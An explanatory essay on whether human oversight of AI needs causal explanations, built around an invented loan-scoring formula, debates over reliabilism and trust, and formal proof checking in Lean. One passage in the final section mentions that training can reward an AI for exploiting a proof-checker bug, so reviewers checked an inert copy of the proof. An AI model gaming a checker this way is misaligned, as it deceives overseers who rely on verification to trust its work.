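# Does human oversight of AI require causal explanations of model behaviour?

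## What overseers check and what a causal explanation is

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch an AI system and can accept, correct, stop or overturn what it does. For example, a radiologist might fix an error in a machine-written report before anyone treats the patient, or a compliance officer might see from a hospital's records that a diagnostic model has got worse and order retraining. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether harms become rarer and milder. They also warn that it fails easily, because overseers can miss wrong outputs, add their own mistakes, or be responsible for a system without the power to prevent harm.

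Overseers can stop at output checking, which means judging whether an output is correct without asking how the model produced it. They can also ask for a causal explanation, which is an account of what made the model give that output and how the output would change if someone changed that cause. Causal explanations of large models are hard to get, so it matters whether oversight requires them. If checking outputs is enough, a bank or a hospital can responsibly run a system that nobody understands, as long as its answers prove correct. If it isn't, much current oversight is incomplete. Philosophers disagree about whether a record of reliability can be enough, and legislators have required oversight without saying much about what overseers must know.

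*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, includes a proposal that an effective overseer needs enough control over the system, fitting intentions, and access to the relevant facts. Whether those facts include the cause of an output depends on the overseer's task.

### A refused loan

An invented lender makes the difference easy to see. Its model computes a score

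s = I − D − P×D − 1

where I is the applicant's income and D the applicant's debt, both in tens of thousands of euros, and P is 1 for a flagged postcode and 0 otherwise. The lender approves when s is above zero. One applicant has an income of 40,000 euros, debts of 20,000 and a flagged postcode, so I = 4, D = 2 and P = 1. Her score is 4 − 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, and the lender refuses.

The flag's only effect is to make the formula count debt twice. Someone with the same income and debt in an unflagged postcode scores 4 − 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 and gets the loan. Real credit models are rarely this short, but anyone can check a claim about this one by hand.

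### Three jobs and who does them

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, also uses a loan-risk system as an example and lists the people involved. A teller enters the applicant's data, and a back-office employee reads the score and decides on the loan. The others are the applicant, the developers, the examiners who audit the system, and the earlier borrowers whose repayment records trained it. These people have three different jobs in oversight.

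The back-office employee must decide whether to follow a single output, the score of −1 on the screen. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight because the overseer can halt, change or override one output before it does harm. The employee is also what Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, calls a first-degree overseer, a person whose involvement could have changed the initial decision.

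Certifying the system means vouching for its reliability, which is how often it gives correct outputs under stated conditions of use. Developers, auditors and regulators do this, mostly with aggregate data collected over days or weeks. They address problems across many cases at once, by retraining the model or limiting its use to certain groups of cases.

The third job is to answer a person who contests a decision. It starts when the applicant objects to a refusal, and it needs a reviewer with the authority to overturn it. Contestability is the ability of an affected person to show that a decision is wrong and have it overturned, so the applicant has to show the reviewer that the refusal was wrong. Laux groups auditors and reviewers as second-degree overseers because both correct decisions that someone else has already made. This grouping may be sensible for institutional design, but it hides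 the fact that an auditor can accept a system that is right 97 times in 100, while an applicant who received one of the three wrong decisions can't.

### Reasons for a decision and causes of it

Someone who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may want a justification for the refusal or may want to know what caused it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon (1978) warned that many why-questions, perhaps most, are requests for justification, and that mixing them up with requests for scientific explanation causes endless confusion. In his example, someone asks why one employee got a larger raise than another, and the answer is that she had been paid less than a male colleague for the same job. That answer justifies the raise, but the employer may have had a different reason for giving it.

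A justification gives reasons to think an output is right, whatever caused the model to give it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what the social sciences know about explanation, distinguishes justifications from causal explanations in nearly the same way. If people whose debts come to half their income often default, that is a reason to refuse the applicant, even if the lender's computer picked its answer at random. The causal explanation, which is true whether or not the refusal was wise, is that the flag doubled the weight of her debt and that without it her score would have been 1.

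Writers on AI do not always distinguish explanations from justifications. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) first equates an explanation with "the reasons or justifications" for an outcome, then defines it as a description of the process that led from inputs to conclusion. Others distinguish the two and prefer justification. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that understanding why a decision is correct does more for procedural fairness, trustworthiness and contestability than seeing the algorithm's inner workings. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that a person who contests a decision needs its rationale as well as transparency about the system. In a credit-scoring example, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) follows European data-protection guidance on what a justification should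 contain: the data the lender used, why those data are relevant, how the lender built the applicant's profile, and how the profile is used in the decision. A lender could supply much of this without disclosing its formula.

If overseers rely on justifications alone, the lender could send the same accurate default statistics to every applicant it refuses, and none of these applicants would learn about the flag.

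A causal explanation can be convincing but false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model did. Its example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then produces a rationale for another model's decision. The generator's training rewards text that resembles what people write, but doesn't require the text to reflect how the other model reached its decision. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge reads it beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes it is the model's reasoning.

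For the loan formula, "Your employment history is too short" is a plausible explanation but clearly unfaithful, because the formula has no such input. "Your debts are too high for your income" is harder to classify. Debt did play a causal part, since she would have got the loan with debts below 15,000 euros. But she would also have got it with the same debts in an unflagged postcode. The explanation is true, but it leaves out the role of her postcode, which is probably what she would most want to know.

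If a model is a one-line formula, anyone can settle such points by arithmetic. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can't observe a language model's decision process directly. They use indirect measures of faithfulness that rest on different assumptions, so the results can vary across tasks and models.

### Cause as what an intervention changes

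The notion of cause used here comes from interventionism in philosophy. An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what else changes. C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. Falling barometer readings accompany storms because air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain. The push has to be surgical, meaning that it can affect storms only through the needle. If the experimenter checks the air pressure first and sets the needle to match, the needle and storms will still be correlated, and the test won't show whether one causes the other.

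An auditor of the lender can face a similar problem if people in flagged postcodes also earn less. Refusals would then cluster in those postcodes even if the formula contained no P, so the auditor could not tell from a table of refusal rates whether postcode or income was responsible. Comparing the applicant with a neighbour across the postcode boundary would not settle this either if the neighbour's income differs. The auditor can test the postcode's effect by taking the applicant's own file, changing P from 1 to 0, leaving everything else the same and recomputing the score. The score goes from −1 to 1, so the postcode was a cause of the refusal.

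Her debt was also a cause, and so was her income, since any income above 50,000 euros would have brought approval. The definition gives no way to choose among these causes.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, a causal explanation answers questions about how things would have turned out under other conditions. A generalisation that holds under more interventions can answer more of these questions, which makes it a better explanation. For example, "The flag subtracts two points" is correct for this applicant but wrong for anyone with a different amount of debt. "The flag subtracts one point for every ten thousand of debt" is correct for everybody, including people with no debt, for whom the flag changes nothing.

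In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort causal claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. The lowest rung covers correlations, such as whether flagged applicants get more refusals. The middle rung covers the effects of interventions, such as whether changing the flag changes the refusal rate. The top rung covers claims about individual cases, such as whether a particular applicant would have got the loan without the flag. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. For the lender, answering the top question takes one line of arithmetic. For large language models, Joshi and colleagues consider claims of that kind largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. They also find that researchers often state results from the lower rungs in the language of the higher ones.

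### Inputs, internal computations and training

An intervention can change a model's input features, its internal components or its training data. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, classify explanations by these three targets. They argue that the methods for all three share most of their mathematics and differ mainly in what they vary.

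Changing P in the applicant's file is an intervention on an input. An explanation by internal computations describes what happens between input and output. The lender's formula has an intermediate quantity, the product P×D, which equals 2 for this applicant. If we hold it at 0 and leave her postcode and debt as they are, the score becomes 1, the same as without the flag. The postcode therefore affects the score only through that product.

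*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a slightly more complex circuit. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1. One gate gives 1 if the first two inputs match and 0 otherwise, a second gate does the same for the other two, and a third compares the results of the first two gates in the same way. When every input is 0, the output is 1. Changing the third input to 1 means the second pair no longer matches, so the output falls to 0. But if the second gate is held at 1, changing the third input has no effect on the output, because that input can affect the output only through the second gate.

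An explanation by training gives the reason the formula contains P×D. Developers could remove the old loans from flagged postcodes, retrain the model and see whether the product disappears. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, compares this kind of explanation to a doctor telling you that your symptoms are identical to those of past patients who had cancer, and an explanation by inputs to pointing at the patch on the scan. He has doubts about how far explanations by training can be trusted for neural networks, because different examples influence two networks that start with different random weights, even when both are trained on the same data in the same order.

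### Why access to every weight is not enough

Opacity means that a system's steps are available but too many or too unfamiliar for a person to follow. *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* also uses the word for deliberate secrecy and for a reader's lack of technical training. If the lender hides its formula, publishing that one line solves the problem, but opacity in the narrower sense remains even after a system's steps are published.

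Søgaard asked which property of deep neural networks makes them unreadable, by adding one property at a time to simple models that people can read. He found that size was enough to make the models unreadable, but continuous numbers and nonlinear functions were not. A person can follow a decision tree with three conditions, but not one with a million. He gives the example of a program that sorts film reviews by counting favourable and unfavourable words. When a short review has four good words and two bad ones, "these four outweigh those two" explains the verdict. As reviews grow longer, the words that mattered become too many to hold in short-term memory, although each step is as simple as before.

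Opacity also depends on the person and on what that person wants to explain. Zednik takes this from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to somebody who does not know all of its relevant elements. Individual weights may not be the relevant ones. Networks often form internal representations that don't correspond to any single weight, and developers, who can typically read every weight, are often the first to ask for an explanation.

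Geiger and colleagues show the same thing with a small neural network that implements their circuit. It has 13 variables and 36 weights, 34 of which are 1, −1 or 0. Although the network can be written out in a few lines, hardly anyone would see from the weights that it compares two pairs and then compares the results. To establish that, Geiger and colleagues have to say which groups of numbers in the network stand for which gates, and then show that interventions on the network and on the circuit have matching effects. They compare this to neuroscientists with unlimited power to record and alter neurons, who would still have most of the explaining left to do.

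Knowing how training works isn't enough to understand a network either. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first course often write the training algorithm, but no one can survey the trained network. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that designers with full access to the learning process may still not understand how the network learns.

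### What each job asks about the refusal

The back-office employee wants to know whether −1 is the right answer for this person. This involves checking that the income, debt and postcode are correct, and judging whether she would repay. If she is refused, there will be no repayment record to test that judgement against. An employee who knows only the score can compare it with their own impression of the file, while one who knows that the flag tipped the result can ask more specifically whether the postcode is informative about this borrower.

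An examiner reviews the refusal as one of thousands of decisions, and asks how often the lender's decisions are correct, for which groups, and whether that accuracy will hold next year. The product P×D is relevant to the last question. If the flags reflect old defaults and the neighbourhoods have since changed, past accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy for the indebted people who live there now, and a test set with few such people would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

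The applicant has to find an error that changes the decision. Suppose the file overstates her debt and the true figure is 16,000 euros. Proving the mistake would not get her the loan, because the corrected score is 4 − 1.6 − 1.6 − 1 = −0.2. If the true figure were 14,000 euros, proving it would get her the loan. If every figure in the file is right, she can still object that her postcode is not a proper reason for counting her debt twice, provided someone has told her that the lender did this.

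## Philosophical arguments over whether reliability is enough

The lender could tell its staff, the examiners and the applicant that the model judges loans correctly more often than people did. Several philosophers think an answer like this can justify using a system nobody understands. They take their best examples from medicine.

### Medicine that works without a known mechanism

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) thinks medicine can accept opaque AI on terms similar to those on which it accepted aspirin, which doctors prescribed for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out the argument. Medical practice has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, and doctors explain their own decisions imperfectly. A less accurate diagnostic system misses more diseases and sends more patients for needless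 tests, and doctors have a duty to prevent those harms. So where medicine does not know the causes of a disease, nobody should choose a less accurate system because it is easier to explain.

London's argument applies only if we have to choose between accuracy and explanation. Buijsman cites several studies that looked for a clear trade-off between the two and did not find one. If a readable model does as well as an opaque one, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque one.

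The comparison with drugs also sets a higher standard of evidence than a diagnostic model's score on old cases can meet. In a modern drug trial, researchers give the drug to randomly chosen patients and withhold it from others. Because this is an intervention, it can show that the drug causes recovery even if nobody knows how. The model's score shows only how well its outputs match the recorded diagnoses. An equivalent trial would give the model to randomly chosen doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. A hospital with good results from such a trial could reasonably certify the model without an explanation of any output.

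London's argument is much weaker for someone who contests a decision. A patient who doubts a diagnosis can often get another test, so she may not need to know how the model reached it. A loan applicant can't check a refusal this way, so contesting it may require knowing how the model reached it.

### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, the philosopher who developed it, compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's is likely to be good too, but not if a bad machine made today's by chance.

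Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply reliabilism to computer simulations, which run through too many steps for anyone to check. Under their computational reliabilism, a researcher who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it is justified, even if she cannot follow the steps. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend this view to medical AI. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that if it is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right.

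In ordinary reliabilism the process only has to be reliable, and the believer needs no evidence that it is. Durán and Formanek consider this too lax for science. They want researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods that established the reliability. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods segregate is worthless if the random-number generator that sets the starting positions isn't random. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence:

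- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares the results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models share, and for the common structure that produces them.
- The history of successful and failed uses of the same techniques.
- The judgement of experts.

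Their example of robustness analysis is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and the other blocks of population linked by travel. The two simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but in the second, 5–10% more of the population was affected. The researchers attributed the difference to the second simulation's assumption that people within a block mix evenly.

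They could do that because they knew what each simulation assumed, and nobody has a comparable list of assumptions for a trained neural network. Verification is also harder to apply, since there is no mathematical theory of skin cancer for a diagnostic network to solve correctly. Durán and Jongsma accept that some of the indicators need adjusting for AI. They put most weight on expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek had called "a rather weak source" on its own. They also add transparency to the indicators and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. This is a large concession, because the article's abstract presents computational reliabilism as a theory that doesn't require transparency. Commentators doubted that the theory could replace transparency, and Durán and Jongsma's *Response to our reviewers* (2021) attributes this partly to a practice "too deeply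 rooted in transparency".

Experts also need to know what a system relies on before they can object to it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, discuss a network that reportedly picked out criminals from photographs of faces with about 95% accuracy. They are willing to call it reliable but say no judge should trust it. Buijsman thinks computational reliabilism would class such a system as unreliable, because experts know that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality. Both objections are easy to make because the network receives only faces. A system that reads a whole patient record could rely on something just as unsuitable without any expert noticing. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* describes a sepsis model from the health-records company Epic that based its predictions on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as an order for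 a diagnostic test. Such predictions can be correct without giving clinicians any new information.

Durán and Jongsma counter that software that explains an opaque model is usually opaque as well, so a doctor has no better reason to believe the explanation than to believe the model. A second program to explain the first would have the same problem, and so on without end. This is a good reason to distrust an explanation that only looks convincing, but the argument is weaker against one that makes testable claims. Anyone who doubts that the postcode caused the applicant's refusal can change the flag and recompute the score, without a further explanation. Reliabilism has its own regress, because each method that establishes reliability must itself be reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

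Even a fully reliable output does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. For safety's sake, some doctors would start antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a doctor can be justified in believing the output without being justified in acting on it. This doesn't help the case for causal explanation much, since the doctors disagree about which risk to take, and knowing how the algorithm works wouldn't resolve that.

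### Discrimination, disagreement and double standards

Maya Krishnan (2020), whose paper Buijsman summarises, examines three reasons for wanting to understand a model's workings, including to justify belief in its outputs and to detect discrimination. On justification, she gives the reliabilist answer that a model's reliability is enough. On discrimination, she replies that the distribution of outcomes is enough to reveal bias, and that developers can reduce bias without understanding the model.

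This is largely right for examiners, who can compare refusal rates across postcodes without seeing the formula. But the lender could then even out the rates by approving more people without debts in the flagged postcodes. The rates would look fair even though the formula still counted the applicant's debt twice.

Krishnan's remaining reason is reconciliation, which means combining a person's judgement with the model's output when they differ. She suggests that the person only needs to know which features the model used. Suppose the back-office employee knows that the model used income, debt and postcode, and that the applicant's neighbourhood has recovered and its borrowers now repay as well as anyone. He still can't tell how far to correct the score of −1 unless he knows how much the postcode changed it. If the flag lowered the score by a tenth of a point, the applicant should still be refused,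 but if it lowered the score by two points, she should get the loan.

John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. According to Durán and Jongsma, Zerilli's group rejects the assumption that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers, and denies that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. People give reasons for their decisions afterwards, and others generally accept those reasons. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors take responsibility for MRI scans without fully understanding the scanner.

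The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen denies that developers can take responsibility, as knowers, for how an opaque system processes information. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies that purely human scientific research also leaves some uncertainty about its conclusions, because induction can always go wrong.

The double-standard argument succeeds against anyone who demands a complete account of a model's workings, since no human official could give one of their own brain. It also shows that after-the-fact reasons are a weak guide to causes, whoever gives them. *Justifiability and AI* mentions critics who regard explanations as mere rationalisations when they come from separate software that approximates the model, and people rationalise too. But where officials have to give reasons for a refusal, equal treatment would require reasons for a machine's refusals as well. Buijsman notes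 that colleagues can judge a person's stated reasons and disagree with them, even if the person explains themselves badly. He suspects that people explain important decisions to each other because doing so improves those decisions, but he offers no direct evidence.

### Trusting a system that nobody can explain

A short exchange in 2025 put the question in terms of trust. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) accepts that some kinds of trust require explanation, but argues that these kinds don't suit AI. In *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), a radio interview on Philosopher's Zone, he gives the example of trusting someone to look after your cat. If this means counting on their goodwill, you have to understand why they act as they do. He thinks current AI systems have no goodwill to understand. He says more modest kinds of trust do suit AI, such as using something without constantly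 questioning it, and that a good record is enough for these.

Baron imagines that you find an alien device in a field. It recommends recipes that keep turning out well, so you come to rely on it, though nobody could explain it even in principle. He considers this reliance reasonable. In his view, an explanation would make it easier to rely on the device but isn't necessary.

Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. According to Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Fan holds that opacity makes AI systems inappropriate to trust. Robertson mostly agrees with Baron and finds his argument stronger than Fan does.

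Much of this dispute is about how to define trust. Durán and Pozzi define it as reliance plus an "extra factor" such as goodwill or responsibility, and the back-office employee can use a score without either. But he does need the score to have a good record. Such a record is unusually easy to get for the recipe device, because you taste every dish and a bad one only spoils a dinner. By contrast, the lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

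Baron does not extend his conclusion to people who want to challenge a decision. In the interview, he considers a case in which Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, pursues someone for a debt calculated by an AI system. He thinks it is unsatisfying if officials can only say that the AI worked it out, and that the person should get an explanation that lets them challenge the decision if they need to. Cheon (2025) also distinguishes between the people involved, and holds that explicability gives recipients of decisions a warrant for trust and gives decision-makers more autonomy.

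### Reliable on which cases

All these arguments assume that someone has established the system's reliability. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a track record alone can't establish it. The record of deep learning in general doesn't help, because nobody has counted the failed attempts to train a model. The record of a particular model is better evidence, but training often produces many models that do equally well on the test data and behave differently in use. In many fields, unusual cases are also much more common in total than a bell curve would suggest, and a test set can contain only some of them. Because the models are opaque, scientists can't inspect them and discard the ones that learned the wrong thing.

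Duede thinks scientists can still be justified in relying on deep learning, but on different grounds from those for trusting a human expert or a thermometer, which depends on known physics. He also says that opacity stops mattering when someone can verify the output independently, as when an astronomer can look at the image and see the galaxy the network found. This exception is important for anyone who has to accept a single output.

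A system's reliability also depends on which cases one counts. Suppose the lender's model got 97% of 10,000 decisions right, leaving 300 errors. Suppose also that 200 of the decisions concerned indebted people in flagged postcodes, and that 100 of the errors fell on them. The model would be right 50% of the time for that group and about 98% of the time for everybody else. The process that refused the applicant is therefore 97% reliable under one description and 50% reliable under another. Reliabilism alone does not determine which description to use, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem.

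Durán and Jongsma recognise a version of this in medicine. They note that IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

An examiner could find the lender's problem from outputs alone if they thought to check indebted people in flagged postcodes. However, there are far too many possible groups to check them all, and one that combines debt with postcode is easy to overlook. An examiner who knew that the formula multiplies the flag by the debt would check that group first. Here, a causal explanation is mainly useful for deciding what to test.

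### An accurate model in an inaccurate procedure

Buijsman starts from his opponents' own standard. He reads London, Krishnan, and Durán and Jongsma as holding that a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough, an idea he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. The usual example is a criminal trial, which is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Buijsman says that this standard concerns the accuracy of the final decisions, which in high-stakes settings a person usually makes with the model's advice. He cites an experiment in which people given advice that was 86% accurate were slightly less accurate (53.9%) than people without it (55.5%).

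A small calculation shows how this can happen. Take a yes-or-no decision and a model with accuracy a. The overseer keeps a share k of the model's right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones. The accuracy of the final decisions is

a×k + (1 − a)×c

If the model is right 90% of the time, and the overseer keeps 80% of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones, 77% of the final answers are right (0.72 + 0.05). An overseer who rejects one in nine right answers would have to correct every wrong one to match the model's 90%.

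On these numbers, the lender would do best to remove the overseer. Buijsman replies that high-stakes systems are unlikely to run unsupervised, partly because rules such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight. He therefore assumes that a person will be there and asks how to make that person useful.

Buijsman believes explanations would help but concedes that the evidence is limited. In most experiments, showing people how much each input mattered, or a small change that would have reversed the output, did little to improve their decisions. These displays also failed to help people predict what the system would do next, so Buijsman infers that they never gave people an understanding of the system, and that the experiments are weak evidence about what real understanding would achieve. His inference is fair, but it leaves his main claim with little support. The claim could also become impossible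 to refute if every explanation that fails to help is counted as not having been understood.

In the few successful studies he cites, the explanations suited the task and made the answer easier to check. Such explanations need not be causal. If a chatbot answers a puzzle and gives a worked solution, you can check the solution line by line, whether or not the chatbot found its answer that way. The worked solution is a justification, in the sense used earlier. These studies may show only that overseers need better justifications.

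The other half of Buijsman's argument concerns mistakes people discover later. Someone who accepts the facts in their file but objects to the reasoning, as the loan applicant might, first has to know what the reasoning was. Buijsman considers a proposal by Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer that would let people suggest an alternative decision rule and test it against the system's own. He thinks this is hard to do if nobody knows the system's rule. Even if the alternative gave the person a better result, that alone would not show what was wrong with the old rule.

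Developers face a similar difficulty when they try to prevent a mistake from recurring. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. The cause is easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour, but most errors are harder to diagnose. Buijsman admits that hoping for targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because developers can do little to a network except retrain it. He finds methods for changing a network's internal parts promising, though the changes can have unintended side effects.

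He concedes that if an opaque system still produces better final decisions despite these problems, outcomes give no reason to reject it. He also accepts that he cannot demand explanations outright, because current methods cannot supply proper ones and the demand would therefore rule out AI in high-stakes settings altogether. He finds further support in arguments from self-advocacy and democratic legitimacy, but does not treat them as grounds for a ban either.

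### Keeping opaque AI away from the final decision

Buijsman therefore proposes that organisations use opaque AI only where a person can explain the final decision without mentioning the AI, and that they avoid systems whose output is more or less the decision itself, with a human left to check it.

The first example is a system for suspected sepsis that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best tell them apart. The clinician then decides from the test results, which she knows how to read. The second is a Swedish breast-screening study in which one radiologist and one AI system examined the same images independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. A flag from either could lead to further tests. According to Buijsman, this arrangement saved a lot of work and found more cancers. The third, from another paper by Zerilli and colleagues, is a health insurer that automatically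 pays any claim with a high enough score. An employee judges the remaining claims without AI assistance, so every rejection comes from a person who can give reasons for it.

The lender could copy the insurer by having the model approve everyone who scores above zero and having an employee who never sees the scores judge everyone else. The applicant could then argue their case to a person. Examiners would need to certify only the automatic approvals, and they could use repayment records to check how good those were.

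But the proposal justifies the final decision, and the AI remains one of that decision's causes. If the sepsis system had suggested a different test, the clinician might have made a different diagnosis. Her explanation will cover the tests she ran, but probably not those nobody suggested. Buijsman assumes that clinicians will remain good at judging which tests a patient needs, which may be optimistic if a machine chooses the tests every day. In the screening example, a woman whom only the AI flagged will get no explanation of what it detected, although the follow-up tests will show whether it was right.

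The insurer's arrangement can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose people in two towns submit 1,000 equally valid claims each, and the system automatically pays 900 from the first town but only 500 from the second. If the employee wrongly rejects one in ten of the claims she reads, 10 people in the first town and 50 in the second will lose money they were owed. All 60 can ask for her reasons and try to show she was wrong, but the people in the second town can't learn from those reasons why so many more of their claims went to her.

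## What can be learned from a model's outputs alone

Sometimes people can check an output so thoroughly that they don't need to know where it came from. Mathematical proof is the strongest example. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as a conventional paper in English. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The certification didn't require anyone to read all 17 million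 lines, which would be impossible in a day.

### What a proof checker verifies

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof justifies every step from the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the system, checks that a rule allows each step and rejects the proof if even one step doesn't follow.

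Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists four questions to ask first when reading that a theorem has passed such a check. Does the statement in Lean match the theorem people care about? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement and no other? Is the proof valid? Computers answered the last three for the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it ends in the right statement, and several checkers accepted the proof.

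The number of checkers matters because Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false proof through, and may have others. Several programs written by different people in different languages are unlikely to share the same flaw. Sutherland (2026) logged the results on the day of release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One independent checker took 28 minutes and another took a little over three. Two older versions stopped without a verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof.

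Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. Durán and Formanek could not say where the chain of methods used to justify other methods ends. For these two checkers, it ends in assumptions that mathematicians already rely on for nearly everything else.

### What people still have to read

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive integers and n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that compiles and looks right, but it uses the natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean. The statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and a competent reader would notice the error.

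The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes one line in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, and experts had examined it long before anyone had a proof. It is that if ζ(s) = 0, where ζ is the zeta function, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes each condition in turn to show what it does. Without the condition that excludes negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 isn't ½.

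An early version of the library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude 1, and two mathematicians pointed out the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one, about −0.977. If the assigned value had happened to be 0, that version of the statement would have been trivially false.

Other statements take far more reading to check. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose definitions alone take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof is some evidence, because a mistake in a definition often makes a theorem false and so impossible to prove, but a mistake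 can also make a theorem easier to prove.

In October 2026, the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. In around 38 of 290 such cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but someone who saw only that the code had passed the checker could easily have assumed so.

### Why the origin of a proof doesn't matter

The kernel would go through the same steps and reach the same result even if Claude had found the proof by luck, or by a method that usually produces nonsense. The proof is a complete justification in the sense used earlier, so a causal explanation of how Claude found it could not make the theorem any more certain.

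A proof's origin affects how suspicious its reviewers should be. Training can reward an AI system for getting a proof accepted, and exploiting a bug in the proof checker would earn the same reward as proving the theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore ran their checks on an inert copy of the proof, where malicious code in the original files could not interfere, so they didn't need to find out whether Claude had tried to exploit the checker.

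The mathematician Benjamin Friedman is less satisfied. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority, and that he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Most people who accept the Riemann hypothesis today are indeed trusting software and the people who ran it. But Friedman wants to understand the mathematics, and an account of what happened inside Claude wouldn't give him that understanding.

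### Proofs about software

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner company Theorem used the same approach on ordinary programs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The starting point was fuzz testing, in which a program feeds a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Even a billion inputs might not include the one that causes a crash. A proof can cover every input up to a certain size, here 64 megabytes, which amounts to more than 2 to the power of 500 million inputs.

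EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs limited to 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library, and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They show only that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, so an image library that turned every picture upside down could pass. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique but warns that verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean very different things by "formally verified".

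The lender could use this kind of proof to show that its software computes I − D − P×D − 1 correctly for every possible file. It can't prove that a particular applicant will repay, because no theorem establishes that. Most of what people want from AI is closer to predicting repayment than to computing a formula.

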